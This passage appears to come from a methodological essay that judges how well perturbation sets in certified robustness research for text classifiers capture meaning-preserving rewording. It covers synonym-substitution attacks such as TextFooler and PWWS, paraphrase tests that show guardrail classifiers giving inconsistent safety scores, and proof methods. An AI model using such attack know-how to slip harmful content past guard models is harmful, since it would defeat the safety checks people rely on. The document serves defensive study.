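Even this definition might not match what the search does. When the search combines two altered versions, it takes each word from one or the other without checking that the words fit together, so it may produce texts that no series of single swaps could reach. The search's choices also depend on the classifier under attack, but a perturbation set should not vary with the classifier if it is to represent a relation between texts.

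Jia and colleagues solved the problem by computing each list once, from the original text, and allowing at most one swap per position. Whether "tedious" can replace "boring" therefore no longer depends on changes to "dull". They also judged each candidate against a fixed threshold instead of keeping the best four, so its admission does not depend on the other candidates. The resulting set has an explicit formula and a quick membership test.

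The drawback of fixed lists is that they don't account for how swaps interact. If "tedious" is on the list for both positions, P(x) contains "a tedious and tedious film". The step-by-step scheme could have excluded this phrase, so in this respect the less exact rule was more sensitive to context.

### Edit budgets

Edit budgets avoid dictionaries and trained models by counting changes. Let d(x,x′) be the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns x into x′. For a budget of k edits,

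P(x) = {x′ : d(x,x′) ≤ k}.

The edits may change characters or words. Turning "film" into "films" takes one character edit, while turning it into "movie" takes five character edits but only one word edit. *CERT-ED* uses a set of this kind, with word edits.

This is the most exact of the constructions. A standard algorithm computes d quickly, and two researchers with the same texts will get the same answer if they agree on what counts as a unit. For word edits, they need a rule for dividing text into words. In the reviews that Jia and colleagues print, for example, "can't" appears as "ca" and "n't", so one word edit could delete the negation.

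Edit budgets are also precise in Brun's sense. The set for three edits contains the set for two, which contains the set for one, so researchers can measure how many edits a classifier withstands. But the scale counts edits regardless of how they change the meaning, so adding "not" counts the same as adding "very". The sets also grow quickly. For a review of 229 words and a vocabulary of 50,000, replacing a single word with any other gives about 11.4 million texts.

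Many experiments test a few randomly drawn texts instead of every text within a set limit on changes. *Where Do Prompt Perturbations Break Generation?* (2026) swaps random characters within words and then deletes some of the words. Each typing error in *Prototype Transformer* is one wrong character in one word. The rule for which changes are permitted in such tests may be exact, but the results apply only to the texts sampled.

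### Regions of embedding space

Texts are awkward objects for a proof because one cannot move smoothly from one text to another. Embeddings are lists of numbers, so each sentence corresponds to a point in a space with many dimensions. A verifier can then prove that a classifier gives the same label to every point in some region. Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Verification*, compare several kinds of region. If E(x) is the point for sentence x, they include:

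- a ball, which contains all points within a distance ε of E(x);
- a cube, which contains all points whose coordinates each differ from those of E(x) by at most ε;
- a box around a sentence and several rewordings of it, which in each dimension runs from the smallest coordinate among their points to the largest;
- a rotated box, which can fit the same points more tightly.

The ideal shape would be the convex hull, the smallest region without dents or holes that contains all the points, but computing it accurately is not feasible in a space with many dimensions.

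An invented example in two dimensions shows the difference. Suppose a sentence and two rewordings lie at (1,4), (2,3) and (3,5). Their convex hull is a triangle with area 1.5. The box runs from 1 to 3 in one direction and from 3 to 5 in the other, so its area is 4. More than half of the box lies outside the triangle, including the corner at (1,3).

Probably no sentence lies exactly at that corner. Each sentence is mapped to a point, but most points don't correspond to any sentence, which Casadio and colleagues call the embedding gap. The inverse function E⁻¹, which would map points back to sentences, is therefore undefined for many points. They report that usually only a tiny fraction of the points in a verified region correspond to valid sentences.

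They also use the term for an embedding's mistakes, such as placing sentences with different meanings close together. The language model Vicuna rephrased one of their test sentences, "i really like too chat to a human. are you one?", as "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?", which no longer asks whether the other party is human. If the region contains the points for both sentences, a successful proof guarantees that the classifier classifies both as questions about being human.

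Regions are perfectly exact about points. They also have decidable membership for sentences. Given a region R, the perturbation set is

P(x) = {x′ : E(x′) ∈ R},

and to test a sentence one computes its embedding and checks whether the point lies in R. But there is no practical way to go from the region to a list of its sentences. A critic of Jia and colleagues can print their word lists and object to "dorky". A critic of a region has to think of sentences and test them one at a time. This makes the set hard to assess by Carnap's method, because judging similarity requires examining the cases that the explicatum covers.

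Jia and colleagues also draw boxes in an embedding space, but only as a step in the proof. Each box encloses the points for all the words in one substitution set. The empty parts of the box may make the proof fail even when the claim is true, but the claim still covers only texts made from the substitution sets. When a region defines the perturbation set, the claim also covers the region's empty parts.

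*Beyond Red-Teaming* (Kezins, Ekka and colleagues, 2026) applies regions to guardrail classifiers, which screen a language model's prompts or replies for harmful content. The regions enclose the points for known harmful texts in the classifier's last internal layer. The paper uses rotated boxes and mixtures of bell-shaped distributions, which give a probability density for each point. These regions explicate the concept of harmful text rather than rewordings of one particular text, but they still show how obscure a region can be. When a proof fails because the classifier gives the wrong answer at some point in the region, nobody can convert that point into the prompt that would cause the error.

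The regions also depend on which harmful examples the researchers collected and how they grouped them. In the main results, the smallest permitted group had 25 members for one classifier, 350 for another and 500 for a third. The points come from the classifier's own internal layer, so each classifier has its own region, and certificates for two classifiers on "the harmful region" would cover different sets. Kezins and colleagues moved to this internal space because they regard defining a workable and meaningful neighbourhood of texts as an open problem.

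### Paraphrases from a language model

Word lists cannot change the order or length of a text, and edit budgets large enough to cover such changes also admit a lot of nonsense. Language models can produce complete paraphrases. According to *Hallucination-R1* (2026), existing studies typically construct sets of paraphrases with fixed rewriting strategies, similarity filters or criteria that favour variety.

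Pinneri and Louizos (2025), in *Guarding the Meaning*, used paraphrase sets to test guard models (guardrail classifiers). They instructed a language model, Qwen 1.5 4B, to rephrase a reply while keeping its meaning and tone. The same model then judged which paraphrases had kept the meaning, and the researchers discarded the rest. They also wrote two sets by hand, each with 15 to 18 ways of refusing to answer or agreeing with a user.

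Their condition for perfect robustness has the same form as a certificate:

for every a in A, label(G(a)) = label(G(a₀)),

where a₀ is the original reply, A is its paraphrase set and G is the guard model. They use the condition for testing and training, and do not present it as a certificate. With a finite list, however, the distinction almost disappears. Someone who runs a deterministic classifier on all 18 sentences and gets the same label each time has proved that the label is constant on that list.

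Pinneri and Louizos counted a reply as unstable if at least one of its paraphrases changed the label. None of the six guard models in their study was fully stable. One model, for example, gave the refusal "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" a safety score of 0.98, but gave "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations" only 0.41. For the larger version of Llama Guard, 83 per cent of the replies with original scores in the middle of the range were unstable, but only 0.25 per cent of those it had rated clearly safe were.

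These percentages depend on the lists of paraphrases. Adding paraphrases can raise the share of unstable replies but cannot lower it, so studies with lists of different lengths are not directly comparable. Results may also change with the style of the paraphrases. Training on the generated sets made the models more consistent overall, and Pinneri and Louizos report that the benefit extended to styles such as legal jargon and pirate talk, but the figures are mixed. For the larger Granite Guardian model, the share of unstable replies among those rated clearly safe rose from 19 to 27 per cent in the unfamiliar styles.

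The lists also depend on which questions the generator refuses to paraphrase. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) asked GPT-4o mini for five paraphrases of each of 53,966 test questions. The model refused in 31 cases, typically because the question contained explicit language or other content that triggered its safety mechanisms. The perturbation sets for those questions contain only the original, whether or not other wordings exist.

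Instead of storing a list, researchers can treat the generator as a probability distribution. A language model that samples freely gives almost every text some probability, however small, so "all the texts that it could produce" would be a useless perturbation set. The claim has to be statistical. If D(x) is the distribution of altered texts for x, it takes the form

Pr[f(x′) = f(x)] ≥ 1 − ε, for x′ drawn from D(x),

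with a stated level of confidence. If 100 independent draws produce no change of label, for example, one can be 95 per cent confident that the probability of a change is below about 3 per cent. The claim covers typical draws and allows rare exceptions.

*Harnessing non-adversarial robustness in large language models* (2026) uses both approaches, but it changes spacing and layout rather than wording. For each example, it draws new random changes, such as odd spaces and invisible characters. For layout, it uses a fixed list of 200 formats and sets aside 30 of them (15 per cent) for computing its certificates. One can check whether a particular format is on the list, while the corresponding question for a random change is how likely it was.

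### Settings, versions and random choices

Nearly all these constructions are exact only relative to choices that someone has to record.

| Construction | What a researcher must state to fix it | How to check whether a text belongs | What it can grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| WordNet synonyms | Edition, treatment of senses, any filter | Look up each word | Number of swaps |
| Embedding neighbours | Word vectors, number of neighbours, distance limit, language model and its threshold | Compare each word with its list | Distance between words, number of swaps |
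| Edit budget | Unit of text, permitted edits, size of budget | Compute the edit distance | Number of edits |
| Embedding region | Embedding model, shape, size or enclosed examples | Embed the text and locate its point | Size of the region |
| Stored paraphrases | The list itself | Search the list | Nothing, unless the list includes scores |
| Distribution over paraphrases | Model version, instructions, sampling settings, any filter | No yes-or-no answer | Probability of each text |

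A perturbation set can depend on such choices without being defective, just as Carnap's behavioural definition of synonymy was relative to a speaker and a time. But a description that leaves a choice open fits several sets, which makes it ambiguous by Brun's standard. Strong results cannot compensate for this ambiguity.

The attack by Alzantot and colleagues has been defined in two ways. Their paper limits the Euclidean distance between words to 0.5. *TextAttack* (2020), a software framework that reimplements published attacks, also lists a limit of 0.5, but applies it to a mean squared distance. If this is the square of the Euclidean distance, the software allows words up to about 0.71 away. It also adds a ban on changing the same word twice. Someone who reported robustness to "the Alzantot substitutions" could mean either set.

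Similarity filters have the same problem. Chiang and Lee found that some attacks compare the embeddings of whole sentences, while most compare only a short passage around the changed word. The same threshold can therefore admit different texts.

Random choices are harder to deal with, because two runs of the same paraphrase generator can produce different lists even with every other setting identical. Publishing the paraphrases for 1,000 test texts removes the ambiguity for those texts, but it does not define a perturbation set for the next text a user submits. A finite list therefore does not meet Carnap's requirement for rules that govern the use of a concept.

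A researcher could instead publish the generator with its random seed, the number that determines its sequence of random choices. If the software and hardware reproduce each run exactly, this gives a definite set for any text, with decidable membership. The method works only while the model remains available, which users of a commercial service cannot ensure. Membership would also be arbitrary, because a paraphrase could belong to P(x) under one seed and not under another, although every reader would judge it the same way.

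## Whether the sets match what people count as the same meaning

A perturbation set can be exact and still contain texts that no reader would accept as rewordings of the original. Such a set fails Carnap's criterion of similarity, which requires that an explicatum be able to replace the explicandum in most cases. Brun argues that "most cases" cannot mean a simple count, because the explicatum must work in the cases relevant to its purpose.

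People who rely on a robustness certificate want to infer that the classifier will give a message the same label when it is reworded without changing its meaning. How far a perturbation set may differ from readers' judgements of sameness in meaning therefore depends on how each difference affects that inference.

### Which error is worse

Carnap thought it worse for an explicatum to be too wide than too narrow. In a discussion of Hempel's account of confirming evidence, he called excessive narrowness "a much less serious objection". A plausible reason is that scientists use the concept to claim that particular observations support a theory. If the explicatum is too narrow, they overlook some real evidence, but the claims they do make are correct. If it is too wide, they treat irrelevant observations as support.

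A certificate uses its perturbation set differently, because its guarantee applies to every text in the set. Adding texts therefore strengthens the guarantee. If the set contains every meaning-preserving rewording, the certificate covers them all even if the set also contains other texts, but a set that is too narrow leaves some rewordings uncovered. This suggests that omission is the more serious error, which reverses Carnap's ranking.

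Over-inclusion does more harm when the extra texts have a different correct label. Replacing "best" with "better" leaves a positive review positive, so a good classifier can give both versions the same label, and the only drawback is that the proof must cover more texts. If the set also allows "bad" in place of "good", no classifier can both label the two versions correctly and have a certificate. A single text with a different correct label rules this out, even in a set of 10^31 texts. Training a classifier to be certified on such sets would push it to ignore the difference between "good" and "bad".

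So Carnap's ranking seems right for extra texts that change the correct label and wrong for those that change only the meaning. This fits Brun's conclusion that one has to decide case by case what similarity requires. Carnap also approved of explicata that are wider than their explicanda, such as a concept of velocity that includes zero velocity.

An omission is also less harmful if the certificate names its set. The claim "No combination of swaps from this list changes the label" can be true however short the list is. The omission matters more when someone shortens the claim to "robust to rewording", which also covers rewordings that aren't on the list.

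### Checking synonym lists against a dictionary

Chiang and Lee looked for over-inclusion by comparing word swaps with WordNet. They examined 4,140 news reports altered by an attack called PWWS, which replaces words with pooled WordNet synonyms. The altered reports had fooled a BERT-based classifier that sorts news into world, sports, business, and science and technology. Chiang and Lee used a program to identify the sense of each original word in its sentence, then checked whether the replacement was a synonym for that sense.

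The attack made 26,600 word replacements, of which only 5,398 (20.2 per cent) matched the original word's sense in context. Another 20,055 (75.4 per cent) were synonyms for some other sense of the word, as "urge" would be for "recommend" in a film review. About 3.8 per cent were different forms of the original word, such as a noun in place of a verb, and most of these made the sentence ungrammatical.

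Lists that come from embeddings or language models contain even fewer synonyms. Chiang and Lee took words that another attack, TextFooler, had replaced in the same collection of news reports, and generated 30 candidate replacements for each word by three common methods. On average, the 30 candidates consisted of:

| Method | Synonyms for the sense in context | Synonyms for another sense | Antonyms | Other forms of the word | Remaining words |
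|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours in counter-fitted embeddings | 0.22 | 1.01 | 0 | 1.55 | 27.22 |
| BERT's guesses with the word hidden | 0.08 | 0.36 | 0.06 | 0.57 | 28.93 |
| BERT's guesses with the word visible | 0.14 | 0.58 | 0.09 | 1.19 | 27.99 |

Even the best method produced fewer than one sense-matched synonym per hundred candidates. Jia and colleagues build their certified sets from each word's eight nearest neighbours in counter-fitted embeddings. A word's eight nearest neighbours cannot include more synonyms than its 30 nearest do. If the pattern in the news reports also holds for film reviews, the certified sets contain on average at most 0.22 sense-matched synonyms per word.

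Attacks usually filter their candidates, so a poor list might still yield good swaps. A common filter accepts a swap only if the embeddings of the two words are similar enough. Chiang and Lee measured how well such a filter works across all possible thresholds, using the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect filter and 0.5 for random guessing. The filter scored 0.980 at separating synonyms from antonyms, as one would expect of counter-fitted embeddings, but only 0.627 at separating synonyms for the right sense of a word from synonyms for a wrong one.

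The score for other forms of the same word was 0.433, which is worse than guessing. These forms lie closer to the original word than its synonyms do, so raising the threshold removes "commend" before it removes "recommends". Filters that compare the embeddings of whole passages did not help either, because antonyms lowered the similarity score about as much as synonyms did.

These results overstate the problem for certificates in some ways. PWWS applies no filter, whereas Jia and colleagues filter their lists by distance and context. An attack also picks the words that do most damage to the classifier, and these may be worse substitutes than a typical word on the list. This second point matters less than it seems, because a certificate has to hold for every combination of permitted words, including the ones an attacker would choose. If the perturbation set includes those swaps, the certificate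 is mistaken about them even if they are unusual.

The standard of comparison is also open to question, because WordNet is itself a set of rulings by its compilers about which words are synonyms. Chiang and Lee therefore compared one exact standard with another. They treat appearing in WordNet as a minimum requirement for a valid swap, and admit that even a sense-matched synonym may not fit the words around it. They also report that the remaining words in their examples are mostly unrelated to the original, but they did not ask people to judge them. Readers may well accept some swaps that WordNet does not list. Since the explicandum is what readers accept as the same meaning, judging how similar the sets are to it requires asking readers.

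### What readers accept

Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019) introduced TextFooler in *Is BERT Really Robust?* and claimed that it preserves a text's meaning, its grammar and the category people would assign it to. Some researchers still take this for granted. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), which presents a large collection of human preferences between long answers to questions, describes TextFooler's replacements as synonyms "that preserve the original meaning".

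Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, tested the claim with human judges. They suspected that it was misleading to ask how "similar" two texts were, as earlier studies had. Texts that differ in only a few words look similar even if those words change the meaning. They instead asked people to rate their agreement that the changes preserved the meaning, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and proposed an average of 4 as the pass mark.

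TextFooler's texts averaged 3.28. In one of them, a film described as a "riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" became a "baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". The attack by Alzantot and colleagues did worse, averaging 2.70. This matters for certification because Jia and colleagues took their word lists from that attack, though texts made under their stricter rules might score higher.

Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021), in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, showed people one swap at a time. For each of four attacks, crowdworkers rated 100 word pairs without context and another 100 swaps within a short passage, with the changed word highlighted. They rated whether the meaning was the same on a scale from 1 to 7, where 5 meant "somewhat agree". TextFooler again did best, but only 24 per cent of its swaps in context averaged above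 5.

Of the PWWS swaps, 21 per cent scored above 5 when the workers saw only the two words, and 13 per cent did when they saw the passage. This drop supports Chiang and Lee's diagnosis, since a synonym for the wrong sense looks acceptable until one reads the sentence. Only 3 per cent of the swaps from BAE, which takes its candidates from BERT, scored above 5 in context, although BAE had the strictest passage-similarity requirement of the four attacks.

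Such ratings depend heavily on the instructions. In a trial run, many workers agreed that replacing "good" with "bad" preserved the meaning. Hauser and colleagues then added a note explaining that it was not enough for both words to fit the sentence, and included test pairs such as "sofa" and "couch" to catch careless workers.

Neither study established whether readers would give the altered texts a different label. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy tested this in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (2023), with 378 adults and nine attacks. The participants read original and altered film and business reviews of up to 50 words and judged whether each was positive or negative. They chose the correct label for 88.78 per cent of the originals and 71.86 per cent of the altered texts, so the attacks account for about 17 percentage points of the errors on the altered texts.

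Results for individual attacks differed widely from the average. For BAE and CLARE, which both take candidates from language models, readers chose the correct label for only 55.4 per cent of the texts, little better than chance. For a faster version of the Alzantot attack, which Dyrmishi and colleagues credit to Jia and colleagues, they chose correctly for 84.2 per cent, which was not a statistically significant difference from the original texts.

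The same attack preserved meaning best, but it scored only 2.67 on a scale where 2 stood for "somehow" and 3 for "almost". This is probably the closest available evidence about sets like those of Jia and colleagues. It suggests that the sets match rewording that keeps the label fairly well, as Jia and colleagues wanted, but match rewording that keeps the meaning poorly. However, the reviews were much shorter than the average IMDB review of 229 words, so errors had less room to build up.

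Other studies of labels and answers also found fewer problems than the studies of meaning. In *Double Perturbation* (2021), annotators judged the sentiment of texts before and after a synonym swap. Their judgement stayed the same for 85 per cent of the original texts and for 71 per cent of the texts that the researchers had already altered to make the classifier vulnerable. In *Adversarial Robustness of Visual Dialog* (2022), which tested systems that answer questions about pictures, crowdworkers judged by majority vote that the correct answer stayed the same after 86.4 per cent of the synonym attacks and changed after 8.1 per cent. They were unsure about the rest.

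These findings therefore conflict partly because the studies tested different explicanda. Replacing "riveting" with "interesting" in a film review may pass if people judge only whether the review is positive or negative, but fail if they judge whether it still says the same thing. The studies also used different attacks and texts, so the difference in questions cannot fully explain the conflict.

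Recent work more often alters whole prompts. For *Brittlebench* (2026), a test of how sensitive language models are to the wording of benchmark questions, three experts judged whether each altered question still contained the information needed for the original answer, and the vast majority did. *perturber* (2026) presents a service that generates altered texts, with a language model judging whether each text keeps its original meaning. The model judged that all of the formatting changes preserved the meaning, but only 74 per cent of the word-level changes did. This agrees with the older finding that swapping words risks changing the meaning, though a language model's judgement is weaker evidence than a human reader's.

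### How small changes add up

Most of the evidence so far concerns single swaps or the texts that attacks produce. But a certificate covers every combination of permitted swaps, and a combination can change the meaning even if each swap alone seems to preserve it.

Part of the problem arises when a word is replaced and its replacement is then replaced in turn. Strict sameness of meaning is symmetric and transitive, but being neighbours in an embedding space is not transitive. Jia and colleagues found links between neighbours that lead from "good" to "bad".

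They had traced these links to see whether there was an easy way to make a classifier robust. If neighbours formed proper classes of synonyms, giving every word in a class the same embedding would ensure that no swap within the class could affect the output. But "good" and "terrible" belong to one linked group, so a classifier built this way could not tell them apart. The nearest-neighbour relation may not even hold in both directions. "Tedious" can be among the eight words nearest to "wearisome" even when "wearisome" is not among the eight nearest to "tedious".

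Measuring every change from the original text, as Jia and colleagues do, prevents this kind of drift. Hauser and colleagues found that TextFooler compared each new version of a text only with the version before it, so the final text's similarity to the original could be far below the threshold. When they kept the same thresholds but compared every version with the original, the attack's success rate fell from 85 to 25 per cent on news reports and from 90 to 49 per cent on business reviews.

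Fixed lists do not prevent errors from building up across different positions. Suppose that each swap preserves the meaning with probability q, independently of the others, and that a text keeps its meaning only if all its swaps do. The probability that a text with n swaps keeps its meaning is then qⁿ. If q is 0.95, this gives

0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36

for 20 swaps. To have a 95 per cent chance that all 20 are valid, each swap would need a probability of about 0.997.

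Perturbation sets contain texts with many more swaps than this. The median set for an IMDB review is about as large as it would be if 103 words had one alternative each. A text chosen at random from such a set would have about 51 swaps. If q were 0.95, the text would have a 7 per cent chance of keeping its meaning. This value of q is only an illustration, and the ratings Hauser and colleagues collected for attacks are far lower.

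Hauser and colleagues used the same reasoning to estimate how many successful attacks preserve meaning. If p(i) is the share of attacks that change exactly i words, their estimate is

p(valid) ≈ p(1)q + p(2)q² + p(3)q³ + …

If q is the share of swaps that readers rated at least 5, this gives about 4 per cent for TextFooler and 1 per cent for BAE. They conclude that 96 to 99 per cent of the attacks they studied do not preserve meaning.

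The estimate assumes that swaps are independent, which Hauser and colleagues admit is false. They think this makes the estimate too generous, because people are probably less willing to accept a text with several changes even if each change is acceptable by itself. But dependence can also make the estimate too harsh, because if bad swaps tend to occur together in the same few texts, more of the other texts will be free of them. With 20 swaps that are each valid with probability 0.95, the chance that all are valid could be anything from 0 to 0.95, depending on how they are related.

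In the experiment by Dyrmishi and colleagues, readers gave texts with more altered words lower ratings for clarity and for preserving the meaning, as expected from the calculation. But the number of altered words had no detectable effect on whether readers chose the correct label. A likely explanation is that reviewers often state their verdict more than once, so several words can change before a reader mistakes a positive review for a negative one.

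This is reassuring about typical texts, but a certificate also covers the least favourable combination. A mildly positive review might stay positive after almost any set of swaps but become negative if every word of praise is replaced with the weakest word on its list. Rating a sample of texts would probably miss that combination, even though it alone would make a certificate for the review guarantee an error.

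### Rewordings that the sets leave out

Showing people texts from a perturbation set can reveal rewordings that do not belong there, but it cannot reveal omissions, because people see only what the set includes. The word lists provide some evidence of omissions. In the vocabulary that Jia and colleagues used, 24,389 of the 50,000 words have no neighbours within the distance limit, so certificates based on these lists cover no replacements for almost half of the vocabulary. The count weights rare and common words equally, so it does not measure what share of the words in a typical review have no replacement.

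Longer lists would still leave out most paraphrases. La Malfa and Kwiatkowska (2021), in *The King is Naked*, argue that research on text borrowed a notion of robustness suited to images. An image classifier should give the same answer when every pixel changes slightly, so a natural perturbation set for an image is a ball around it. The equivalent for text is a ball around each word's embedding, and the permitted replacements are the words inside that ball.

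La Malfa and Kwiatkowska object that this covers only a narrow range of what people do with language. A classifier that is robust in this sense around "the movie was good" will also label "the film was nice" correctly. The certificate does not cover "an enjoyable thriller", although that phrase could express the same opinion of the same film. A larger ball would admit more words with the wrong meaning and may do little to reduce omissions, because it still could not produce a sentence of a different length or structure.

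They propose a different notion, semantic robustness, which starts from a linguistic rule instead of a distance. A rule takes a text and generates others that show some feature of language, such as negation. The classifier is robust to the rule if its average accuracy on the generated texts is at least p − τ, where p is its ordinary accuracy and τ is a small tolerance. For example, a classifier with 90 per cent accuracy and a tolerance of 5 points would need at least 85 per cent on the generated texts.

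Semantic robustness is a broader test of competence with language than constancy under rewording. The negation rule turns "the movie was good" into texts such as "it is false that the movie is good", whose correct label is the opposite, so a classifier passes by changing its output. A perturbation set could therefore be a perfect explicatum of meaning-preserving rewording without covering negation. The thriller example is better evidence than the rules that the sets omit rewordings they should include.

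The rules do show that certified training may teach a classifier little about language. La Malfa and Kwiatkowska trained small networks on short film reviews, some in the ordinary way and some with the bounding method that Jia and colleagues used for their certificates. They then tested the networks on generated reviews with negation, sarcasm or a mixture of praise and criticism. The networks trained in the ordinary way classified about 90 per cent of normal reviews correctly, but only 38 to 51 per cent of the generated ones.

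Robust training mostly did not help. For one type of network, accuracy on mixed reviews fell from 47 per cent to less than 30. For another, accuracy on negation rose significantly, from 38 to about 50 per cent, which is no better than guessing. BERT, which was trained on far more text, scored between 70 and 85 per cent on the three tests without robust training. The robustly trained networks had only about 40,000 parameters, so their results may not carry over to larger models.

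Filters that reduce over-inclusion can make omission worse. Morris and colleagues raised TextFooler's similarity thresholds to the level at which people agreed, on average, that the meaning was the same. With these thresholds and a grammar check, the attack's success rate fell from over 80 per cent to under 20. Hauser and colleagues point out that the thresholds also exclude many lower-scoring swaps that readers accepted.

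*Decodability Is Not Validity* (2026) measures this trade-off. People edited restaurant reviews to change one aspect, such as the opinion of the food, and two language models judged whether each edit had worked. Human readers found that 89 of the 529 edits in the sample had failed. Filtering by the models' judgements removed 84 per cent of the failures (about 75) and raised the share of correct edits from 83 to 94 per cent, but it also removed half of the correct edits (about 220).

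Some of the good edits failed because of problems the human labels did not cover, such as awkward wording, so not all of these rejections were mistakes. The edits were also meant to change part of the meaning, so the rates may differ for paraphrases. If the rates were similar, a filtered perturbation set would omit half of the valid rewordings the generator produced, as well as those it never produced, and 6 per cent of its members would still be invalid.

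## What can be proved and predicted with a perturbation set

A perturbation set could be fruitful, in Carnap's sense, by leading to either theorems or laws. Researchers can prove theorems about a classifier's output on P(x). They might also use the results to predict the classifier's output on rewordings outside P(x), much as a zoologist who knows that an animal is a *piscis* can predict many of its other properties.

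A certificate covers only one classifier and one original text, but the methods that produce certificates rest on theorems that hold for any text and for large classes of classifiers. The two main methods are interval bound propagation, which tracks the permitted changes through a network layer by layer, and randomized smoothing, which takes a vote among the classifier's predictions on many random versions of the text.

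### Interval bound propagation

Imagine a classifier that gives each word a score, adds up the scores and labels the text positive if the total is above zero. The text is "truly good film", and the permitted words have these scores:

| Original word | Permitted replacements |
|---|---|
| truly (0.2) | really (0.1) |
| good (1.0) | fine (0.7), decent (0.6) |
| film (0.0) | movie (−0.1) |

The perturbation set has 2 × 3 × 2 = 12 members. The lowest total comes from taking the lowest-scoring word in each position:

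0.1 + 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.6.

This is above zero, so all 12 versions are positive. The proof needs three minimisations instead of 12 totals, and the saving grows quickly with the length of the text. If 103 words have one alternative each, 103 minimisations cover about 10^31 texts.

Now suppose the list for "good" mistakenly includes "bad", which has a score of −0.8. The lowest total becomes 0.1 − 0.8 − 0.1 = −0.8, and the certificate is lost. Only four of the 16 versions contain "bad", and the classifier is right to label them negative. But a certificate must cover every version in the set, so one wrong neighbour also removes the guarantee for the 12 harmless versions.

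Real networks don't simply add up word scores. Jia and colleagues therefore adapted interval bound propagation from research on image classifiers. It works as follows:

1. Each word has an embedding, also called a vector. For each position in the text and each coordinate of the vector, record the smallest and largest values among the permitted words.
2. Each output of a linear layer is a weighted sum of its inputs. To find its smallest possible value, use the lower limit of every input with a positive weight and the upper limit of every input with a negative weight. Do the reverse to find the largest.
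3. Many networks then replace negative numbers with zero. Apply this operation to both limits.
4. Continue to the last layer. If the interval for the final score lies entirely on the correct side of the decision threshold, every permitted text gets the correct label.

Every interval contains all the values that permitted texts can produce, which makes the proof valid, but it usually contains other values too. Suppose two permitted words have the vectors (1,2) and (3,5), and the next layer subtracts the second coordinate from the first. The true results are −1 and −2. But the intervals only restrict the first coordinate to between 1 and 3 and the second to between 2 and 5, so the result could be anything from 1 − 5 = −4 to 3 − 2 = 1. If the proof needs a negative number here, it fails, even though both words give one. This overestimate can grow from layer to layer.

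Jia and colleagues reduced the slack by training the network to minimise a mixture of the ordinary error and the upper bound on the worst error that any permitted swaps could cause. They also added a layer that learns to rearrange the word vectors so that the intervals fit more tightly. Without this layer, none of their convolutional networks (which read a text in short overlapping stretches) exceeded 52.2 per cent certified accuracy on the reviews they used for development.

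In 2019 the complete method gave the certified accuracy of 74.2 per cent on IMDB. Jia and colleagues also tested it on SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs in which the task is to decide whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. When they allowed swaps only in the second sentence, their best classifier had a certified accuracy of 72.7 per cent on 9,824 pairs.

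Accuracy on unaltered text fell by eight percentage points on IMDB and by four on SNLI, from 83 to 79 per cent. The robust IMDB classifier fitted even its training data poorly. It classified 86 per cent of those reviews correctly, a lower accuracy than the ordinary classifier achieved on reviews it had never seen.

Another of their experiments shows that a classifier with low certified accuracy is not necessarily fragile. They trained a simple SNLI classifier on extra copies of the examples with random swaps. It was still correct on 68.5 per cent of the pairs after a search for harmful swaps, but its certified accuracy was only 7.7 per cent. The share of pairs on which it withstands every permitted swap could lie anywhere between these figures. The number of theorems a perturbation set yields therefore depends on how well the classifier suits the method of proof, as well as on how robust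 it is.

### Randomized smoothing

Interval bounds require access to a network's internal workings. *SAFER* needs only the classifier's output, so it also works with larger models such as BERT. It turns the classifier f into a smoothed classifier, which generates thousands of versions of a text by random substitution, runs f on each and returns the most common label. The certificate applies to the smoothed classifier, not to f.

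Each word has a sampling list, from which the random replacements come, and a separate substitution set, which contains the swaps that the certificate has to cover. Suppose the sampling list for "good" is {good, great, fine, nice} and the one for "great" is {good, great, fine, superb}. The lists share three of their four words, so replacing "good" with "great" in the text affects at most a quarter of the random versions. For any f, the share labeled positive can therefore move by at most 0.25. If it was 0.9, it is still at least 0.65, and the most common label remains positive.

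For a text of L words, let qᵢ be the smallest overlap between the sampling list of word i and that of any permitted replacement, as a fraction of the list. If an attacker may swap every word, the share of any label can move by at most

q_X = 1 − q₁ × q₂ × … × q_L.

The correct label's share might fall by q_X while the runner-up's rises by q_X, so the smoothed classifier has a certificate if the correct label leads by more than 2q_X.

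This condition is hard to meet for long texts. The lead can never exceed 1, so q_X has to be below 0.5. If 50 words have replacements and equal overlaps, each overlap must be greater than about 98.6 per cent. *SAFER* gets such high overlaps by linking words to their synonyms, then to the synonyms of those synonyms, and so on. If the resulting group has no more than 100 words, every member uses the whole group as its sampling list, so the overlap is exactly 1 and swaps within the group do not affect the vote. In a larger group, each word's sampling list contains the 100 members closest to it.

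The limit of 100 is a compromise. With a convolutional network on IMDB reviews, *SAFER* reports these percentages for different limits:

| Longest sampling list | Accuracy on unaltered reviews | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 20 words | 88.5 | 65.6 |
| 100 words | 88.1 | 81.2 |
| 250 words | 84.8 | 80.0 |
| 1,000 words | 67.5 | 65.1 |

Short lists of substitute words overlap too little for many proofs to succeed. Lengthening the lists gives them enough overlap, but it also adds words so distantly related to the originals that the classifier starts to misclassify the reviews.

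Nobody can run f on every random version, so *SAFER* estimates the shares from a sample of 5,000. With two labels, the measured lead must exceed 2q_X by about 0.046 to allow for sampling error. The chance of wrongly issuing a certificate for a given text is then at most 1 per cent.

With BERT, the method reached a certified accuracy of 87.35 per cent on IMDB. An ordinary BERT classifier labelled 91 per cent of unaltered reviews correctly, so the gap between ordinary and certified accuracy was much smaller than in the earlier work. On the same synonym lists, the interval method of Jia and colleagues reached 79.74 per cent with a convolutional network. This is not comparable with the 74.2 per cent they reported themselves, because they used different lists and test reviews.

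*SAFER* also proves that its bound is the best possible given only the shares of the two leading labels. The theorem is about as general as Carnap could have wished, since it covers any classifier, any text and any suitable lists. But for that reason it would hold equally for lists of unrelated words with the same overlaps, so it gives us no reason to prefer lists of real synonyms.

### Certificates for edits

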